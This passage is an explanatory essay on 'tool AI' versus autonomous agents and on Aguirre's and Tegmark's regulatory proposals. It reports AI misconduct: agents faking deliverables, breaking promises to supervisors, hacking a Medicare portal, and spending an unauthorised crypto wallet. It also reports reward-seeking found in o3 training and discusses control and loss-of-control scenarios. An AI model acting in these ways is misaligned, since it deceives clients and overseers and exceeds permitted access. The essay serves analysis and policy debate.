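This is correct, but the two sides may be equal, since permission to drive a car, for example, doesn't help a program translate a letter. The proof doesn't show how large the gap is, so the case that it is large depends on examples like AlphaGo. The proof also concerns the best possible agent, which training may not find. Gwern noted that an agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time for its exploration to pay off. And if the score counts only success at the task, an agent that breaks into a database to find an answer scores as well as one that finds it honestly.

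Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, raises a more troubling point for him. Gwern assumed that Google constantly tests versions of the software on its users to increase usage. Drivers follow the routes, which changes the traffic, and the system then receives data about the new traffic. YouTube went further when it replaced a recommender that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for later effects on viewers. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Viewers still decide what to watch, so the recommender passes Karnofsky's test of reporting without executing. But its training favours suggestions based on their effects on the viewer, and Bengio wants to keep that kind of feedback out of Scientist AI.

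### Drexler's alternative

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the opposing case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people want particular results, such as a translation or a circuit design, and that developers could supply these through many separate AI services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. One of these services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself or pursuing a long-range goal.

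Bostrom had objected in 2014 that special-purpose software could never cover the whole economy, because there are too many tasks and some would change before programmers had finished. Drexler replied that services could create the missing software as the need arose. He also allowed for agents, but as products with limited jobs.

Drexler's case for limited services has held up better than his expectation of separate, specialised systems. Companies now use one general language model for translation, programming and legal research, but they still usually give it one job at a time. A general model can therefore provide a limited service, and whether the service stays limited depends on the permissions and time the operator allows.

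### Chess and Karnofsky's change of mind

In his 2011 emails with Tallinn, which the two published, Karnofsky used chess to support his view. He argued that superhuman chess programs had come from people writing the right algorithm and running it on fast hardware, not from a program that taught itself from the rules. He accepted that self-teaching could work for chess in theory, because a computer can simulate the game exactly, but he thought that for AGI it would require a perfect simulation of the real world. He concluded that people would have to understand intelligence well enough to write it down, and could then use the result as a tool, like Google Maps.

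He was right about the history of chess programs up to then. In December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess and learned by playing itself, starting with random moves. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. DeepMind's researchers wrote the learning and search procedures, but they supplied no human games or chess strategy.

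AlphaZero did only what Karnofsky had conceded was possible in theory. Language models are a bigger problem for his argument, because developers produced broad abilities by training large networks on text, without formalising intelligence or simulating the world. Nobody could read the resulting procedure the way a programmer reads code.

By then Karnofsky already gave the tool–agent distinction less weight. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had once assumed AI experts had a good reason for ignoring the Singularity Institute, and had thought this distinction might be it. In a fuller account that accompanied the post, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that he saw no AI researchers use the distinction against Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after the book appeared, which made him doubt that the distinction mattered. This is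 some evidence that the distinction didn't explain the experts' lack of interest, but much weaker evidence that the distinction is wrong.

Karnofsky's technical reasons were better. He had come to think that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent "much easier and faster" to build than an effective tool. He had also expected a tool to be able to show how it reached its answer, but deep learning made this hard to see. In 2012 he had recognised both possibilities but thought them unlikely. He didn't give up on tools, but he saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

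### Are language models tools?

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it looked much like a tool. The network takes some text and gives a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Ordinary software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The system then stops, and the user can ignore the answer.

But people with goals wrote most of the text that such a network learns to predict. To continue a negotiator's letter well, the network has to capture what the negotiator wants and how they might pursue it. In a later revision of his essay, Gwern wrote that the danger of agents arising inside tools had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

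In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed a middle position in *Simulators*, an essay on LessWrong. On this view, a text predictor is like a physics engine, and the characters it writes are like the objects the engine simulates. A character can pursue a goal even if the predictor has none, just as a simulated storm can move north even though the laws of physics don't favor any direction. Someone worried about what the system will do still has to consider the character, because the user reads the character's words.

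A network trained only to predict text can be described as either a tool or an agent. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, which makes newer models harder to describe as pure predictors, even when they only answer questions.

### How a loop turns a model into an agent

A developer can turn a language model into an agent with a short program:

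```
history = [task]
repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply contains a command:
        result = run(command)
        add reply and result to history
    else:
        show reply to the user and stop
```

Suppose a user asks why a website loads slowly. Without the loop, the model lists likely causes and the user investigates. With the loop, the model might first reply with a command to measure each file. The program runs the command and adds the measurements to the history. The model might then reply with a command to compress a large photograph, and after that with a command to test the page again. The model is the same in both cases, so whether the system is an agent depends on the loop and its permissions as well as on the model.

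This is close to the "master" program from Tallinn's 2011 emails. Karnofsky had doubted that reasonable people would want to connect one, but connecting one to a language model proved easy and tempting. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that customers want agents, so AI companies have a business reason to make them.

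A developer can make `run` wait until the user approves each command. This restores Karnofsky's tool mode at each step, but also the delay that Gwern described. A user who has approved fifty harmless commands may not read the next one carefully.

### How much can agents do alone?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance work. The Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (2026), by 新智元, describes the method. The index contains 240 projects from the marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of them took a human professional more than 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. An agent's score is the share of projects that pass.

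| Date | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July tests, the evaluators added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it cost more to run. Even so, the best score rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026 on work that requires an AI to complete many steps without help.

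Agents still fail most of these projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The index measures ability, so it gives only indirect evidence of demand. It also shows how an agent can resemble a tool to its client. The agent decides how to produce a video, within a budget and a 24-hour limit, but the client decides whether to use the video. This is close to Drexler's services, and it works only if the client can judge the result. According to 新智元, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images for a 3D modelling project, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D model. When the evaluators tried AI reviewers in place of people, the AI reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold.

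### What does training make models pursue?

A model might complete a project because training has made it either follow the client's instructions or produce whatever a grader will score highly. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output during reinforcement learning. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the client wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred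 another. The second copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated:

```
gap = how often copy 1 uses the style − how often copy 2 uses it
```

The style here is the one the grader prefers in the first copy's documents. If the first copy used it 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. The grader's and users' preferences must conflict, because otherwise a helpful model might infer that users like whatever the grader likes.

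Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the researchers set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the gap changed comparatively little. So the later versions had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not to everyone's preferences.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

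| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes the same pattern in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

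This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it has learned about the grader. The evidence covers only the tasks tested, and the trend was stronger on some than on others. Safety training might also have changed the result. The method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, which is the distinction that matters most for Bostrom's fear of a hidden agent.

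Incidents outside such experiments are more dramatic but harder to interpret. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most from May or June. In one case, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Its written reasoning mentioned the question of permission but then described the money as "effectively abandoned".

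In both cases the agent was working on a task people had given it but used a method they had not allowed. That is dangerous, but it doesn't require the model to have a long-range goal of its own. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that the companies largely blamed tasks so difficult that the agents cheated and operational mistakes that left agents with internet access. Forlini also quoted Bengio's explanation that scoring programs had missed earlier cheating and rewarded it, which made it more likely to recur. This fits the o3 results, though nobody has shown that reward-seeking caused these incidents. The 19 cases also don't show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of runs, and it may have missed others.

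The spread of agents and the effects of reinforcement learning therefore raise different problems for tool AI. If OpenAI's system had displayed each command and waited for approval, a researcher could have stopped the Medicare breach. In another case, Højmark and colleagues asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained a stray block of data in which a grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4, and tool mode would not have corrected this.

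## What do Aguirre and Tegmark propose to build instead of AGI?

Companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents, so a safer design won't help much if nobody has to use it. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre want governments to forbid the most dangerous systems and let companies sell the rest. Both work through the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that makes grants and lobbies governments to reduce risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Tegmark, a professor at MIT, was its president when he made his case for tool AI in 2024. Aguirre, a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, co-founded the institute and was its president and chief executive by March 2026 (Hardin 2026, *Statement of shared principles on AI*).

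### Tegmark's case against AGI

At Web Summit in Lisbon on 12 November 2024, Tegmark called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* reported that many people raised their hands when he asked who in the audience wanted AI to cure diseases, but nobody did for AI that would make humanity economically obsolete. He had made the argument more fully a month earlier in a LessWrong post, *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024).

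Tegmark defined a tool as any AI that people can control and use to achieve a particular goal. This includes systems that act, so he counts self-driving cars and today's military AI as tools, whereas a self-driving car is an agent in Karnofsky's sense. Tegmark defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. By his definition, AGI isn't a tool because nobody knows how to control it, but it would become one if someone found out how.

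A commenter, Gordon, asked about the older arguments that tools aren't safer than agents. Tegmark replied that his definition of tool AI excludes any system without a quantitative guarantee of control. Gordon answered that most readers expect a tool to do nothing it wasn't asked to do, and that Tegmark had only renamed what researchers already call safe or controllable AI.

Gordon is right that the definition doesn't help an engineer build anything. It makes more sense as a legal standard. Regulators demand evidence before a company can sell a drug, but they don't tell it which molecules to make. According to Tegmark, a jet engine must fail less than once in a million hours, and a reactor's risk of meltdown must be below one in a million per year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a large neural network.

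Tegmark calls AGI preventable because he thinks no government that understood the danger would want it. Dario Amodei had argued for nearly the opposite policy, an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would get ahead on powerful AI, block its adversaries' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Tegmark replied that the race to AGI, unlike an arms race, has no winner. He called it a "suicide race" because whoever builds AGI first will lose control of it and everyone else will suffer too.

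The two men disagree mainly about how likely that loss of control is. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, a lasting agreement not to race at 80, and losing control of AGI at 0. Its rival has already stopped. If p is the chance of losing control, carrying on alone is worth:

```
100 × (1 − p)
```

This is more than 80 whenever p is below 20%. Tegmark thinks p is far higher, so for him stopping is clearly better. Another commenter put Amodei's estimate of catastrophe at 5–25%, a range that includes 20%, and suspected that Amodei thought permanent authoritarian rule was more likely. A government that feared such rule would also value an agreement less if it couldn't check that its rival was complying.

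Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt safety standards separately, each in its own interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft. They would then harmonise the standards and press other countries to follow. This could work if both governments come to share his view of the risk. But the Future of Life Institute's *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI* reported that, in the same month as his talk, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In 2012 Karnofsky proposed responding to such races with security measures against unsafe agents, and Aguirre has since worked out in much more detail what those measures might be.

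### Aguirre's three-part test

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reads the letters AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is high in autonomy if it carries out long tasks without much supervision, in generality if it can do and learn many kinds of task, and in intelligence if it performs at the level of a human expert. Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that are high in all three, as people are. He would prevent the development of those systems and of superintelligence, which he calls closing the "gate" to them. A system that lacks one of the properties can count as a tool if people can keep control of it, though it may still do harm. Aguirre compares such a tool to a chainsaw, and a system people can't control to a pet tiger.

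The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published a month before the essay, turns the test into a score by setting a system's risk tier to the number of properties it has to a high degree.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High | 1 |
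| GPT-4 as a chatbot | Low | High | Low | 1 |
| o3 as a chatbot | Low | High | High | 2 |
| An agent that plans and runs its own research | High | High | High | 3 |

AlphaFold outperforms any person at its one task and does nothing else. GPT-4 could discuss almost anything, though not reliably at an expert's level, and o3 reached that level in several sciences. The research agent chooses its own experiments, writes the code and works for days without help.

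The chatbots are harder to classify than the table suggests. In the institute's version, a system is autonomous if it can perform many-step tasks without much oversight. Aguirre's version adds systems that "can easily be made to" do so. Since a loop of a few lines of code turns a language model into an agent, his wording puts a chatbot built on any leading model of 2026 in Tier 3, alongside the research agent. His rule is more cautious because an operator can change a model's permissions in minutes. But it also makes it hard to classify advanced coding assistants as tool AI, although Aguirre lists them as examples.

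In a footnote, Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests deliberately training models to be weak at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Bengio's Scientist AI is close to the second idea.

He also suggests combining tools, much as Drexler did. Each part would be far from AGI, and people could follow how the parts work together, so only the whole would be both general and highly capable. Tamsin, a commenter on *The Hopium Wars*, objected that people could use a controllable tool to build an uncontrollable AI, since a harmless "superassistant" is one query away from writing world-ending code. Tegmark agreed that sensible standards would ban unrestricted superassistants and allow more limited ones. Regulators would then have to judge what an assistant can help somebody make,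 as well as what it does itself. Firms would also face the commercial pressure Gwern described to remove the people who monitor a combined system.

For systems with some autonomy, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning an estimate of the probability of failure and a reason to believe that estimate. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof. In his Lisbon talk, Tegmark described how this might work. People would specify what a tool must do, and a powerful but untrusted AI would write the program along with a proof that it meets the specification. A simple checker would then verify the proof, which is much easier than finding it.

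AI has become far better at the second step since then. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. But mathematicians already had an exact statement of the hypothesis. For a tool, somebody would have to state "never resists being turned off" just as exactly for a machine in the physical world, which is the kind of specification Yudkowsky found missing in 2012.

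### How governments would enforce it

Aguirre's plan relies mainly on computing power, because software is easy to copy but advanced chips are scarce and only a few companies can make them. He counts computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers.

| | Total for training | Speed when running |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report above | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
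| Nobody may exceed | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

The two caps are related:

```
10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP per second = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days
```

So a cluster running at the maximum speed would need nearly four months to reach the training cap. By Aguirre's estimates, that cluster would contain about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The cap would allow about 50 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The caps would hardly affect specialised systems like AlphaFold, which took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's total, or two seconds' work for the same cluster.

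The count includes computation that went into a model indirectly. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model, then uses that model to produce training data for a smaller one, which takes another 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The smaller model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so it exceeds the cap even though neither stage does on its own.

To verify all this, Aguirre would use security features like those in modern phones. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages and would need regular permission to keep working. Inspectors could check its location by timing its replies. If a signed reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away, because light can't cover a longer round trip in that time. The United States would first ask companies to pause training runs above the cap, then negotiate with China and other chip-making countries to set up an agency like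 the International Atomic Energy Agency. This answers part of the objection about racing, since a government wouldn't have to take its rival's word, though the rival would still have to agree to the inspections.

The other two measures apply to systems below the caps. Developers of systems high in all three properties would face strict liability, which means they would pay for harm even if nobody proved negligence. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe. Aguirre expects the liability rules to deter companies from building AGI while governments write the tiered regulations, which take longer.

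| Tier | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Nothing | A safety case, if the use is risky enough |
| 2 | Register with the government | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Government approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk and an off-switch nobody can remove |
| 4: above either cap | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Tier 3 is therefore not a complete ban on AGI, but the institute's own version would require a formal proof that people can control the system, and nobody can currently produce such a proof for a large neural network.

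Better algorithms are the plan's most serious technical problem, and Aguirre raises it himself. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP at the start would need about 10²⁵ five years later, less than GPT-4 used. Aguirre answers that the international agency could lower the cap, and admits that governments might eventually have to regulate capabilities directly. But each reduction would extend the cap to more ordinary hardware, so the plan would become more intrusive as it became less effective. It can still slow development for some years, which Aguirre says would buy "valuable time".

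### From the essay to a campaign

Aguirre's next essay, *Control Inversion*, defines the control that *Keep the Future Human* asked for. People must be able to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that nobody could keep all five powers over a superintelligence, because controlling it would be a contest against a faster and better strategist. In the earlier essay, he compared controlling a superintelligence to running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster than the chief executive.

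The five conditions are also hard for tools to meet. People can shut down and overrule a current chatbot, but even its developers understand little about how it arrives at an answer.

The 2026 series *A Better Path for AI* covers more than AGI. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from May, Aguirre discussed four races among companies: for people's attention, for their emotional attachment, to automate their work and to build superintelligence. His alternative is AI built for particular purposes, with limits on who can use it and safeguards outside the model. According to Donline (2026), a supporter's blog, the series' framework keeps the tiers and the controls on computing power, and adds an "autonomy-responsibility framework" that would give companies a financial reason to prefer controllable tools to autonomous agents. The 2025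 plan reserved its harshest liability for systems high in all three properties, so the new framework gives autonomy more weight.

The Future of Life Institute has built a political coalition around these ideas. In March 2026, religious groups, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which contrasts a race to replace people with "trustworthy and controllable AI tools". The institute has since run a national advertising campaign for regulation, and its newsletter describes a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington and a new centre for lawsuits over AI. Much of this campaign concerns harm to children, jobs and families. These concerns may win more support than the risk from superintelligence would alone, but a law against addictive chatbots wouldn't stop a laboratory from training AGI.

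### Is AGI unnecessary?

Tegmark claims that tools can deliver almost everything people want from AI. Weather forecasting supports this claim. Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model had predicted storm paths better than the official US forecasts that season, by up to 30% five days ahead, and had matched them on storm strength. The model does one job and leaves the decision to evacuate to people, so it belongs in Tier 1 with AlphaFold.

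Mathematics is a harder case for him. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's general-purpose AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

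Although the two projects look different, Aguirre's rules would put the AI systems used in both in Tier 3. The rules classify a system by what people can easily make it do. Claude falls in Tier 3 because it can work as an agent, even though Alpöge guided it for much of the work and so used it partly as a tool. OpenAI's agents clearly belong there too. Anthropic and OpenAI would both have needed approval before training and a guaranteed limit on the risk before release. If either model took more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the rules would have forbidden it.

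The running cap might also have stopped OpenAI. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs up to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person, so ten thousand such agents would use up to 10²⁰, which is the cap. Models that reason at length need hundreds or thousands of times more computation to keep up with a person, so a team of that size would have to work much more slowly to stay under the cap.

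General systems achieved these results first, but that doesn't prove that only a general system could. Mathematics is unusually suitable for a tool because a program limited to writing proofs would be narrow, and its users could check every answer by computer. Aguirre suggests an intermediate design, in which developers use half the computing budget for general training and half for a small range of tasks. Nobody has shown that such a system could have proved the Riemann hypothesis. For now, the evidence supports Tegmark on well-defined problems with plentiful data, but counts against him on problems that may need ideas from many fields.

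A specialised tool can still be dangerous in the wrong hands. Aguirre points out that someone who wants chemical weapons today must find chemists willing to help, and an obedient, capable AI would remove that obstacle. Companies can refuse such requests on their own servers, but anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so he wants strict limits on which models developers may publish. He would also put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. That is sensible, but it means that counting how many of the three properties a system has doesn't measure what a malicious user could do with it. Limits on publishing would also leave powerful models with fewer owners, so Aguirre proposes publicly owned AI and a public share in the companies' profits.

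He acknowledges that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost." But he cites the economist Michael Webb, who thought GPT-4-era models could already power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. He also cites modelling by Anton Korinek and colleagues in which automation raises wages up to a point and then makes them collapse, so stopping short of AGI might leave workers better off.

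Aguirre's main reply is that we can reverse a decision to wait but not a loss of control. If AGI later turns out to be safe, "almost everyone" can still enjoy it. Tegmark thinks it would be worth waiting another couple of decades. The case for waiting is persuasive when the benefit is a mathematical proof, which is worth nearly as much in 2046 as in 2026. It is less persuasive when people have a fatal illness that AGI might have cured sooner. How much they would lose depends on how quickly tools can do the same medical research.
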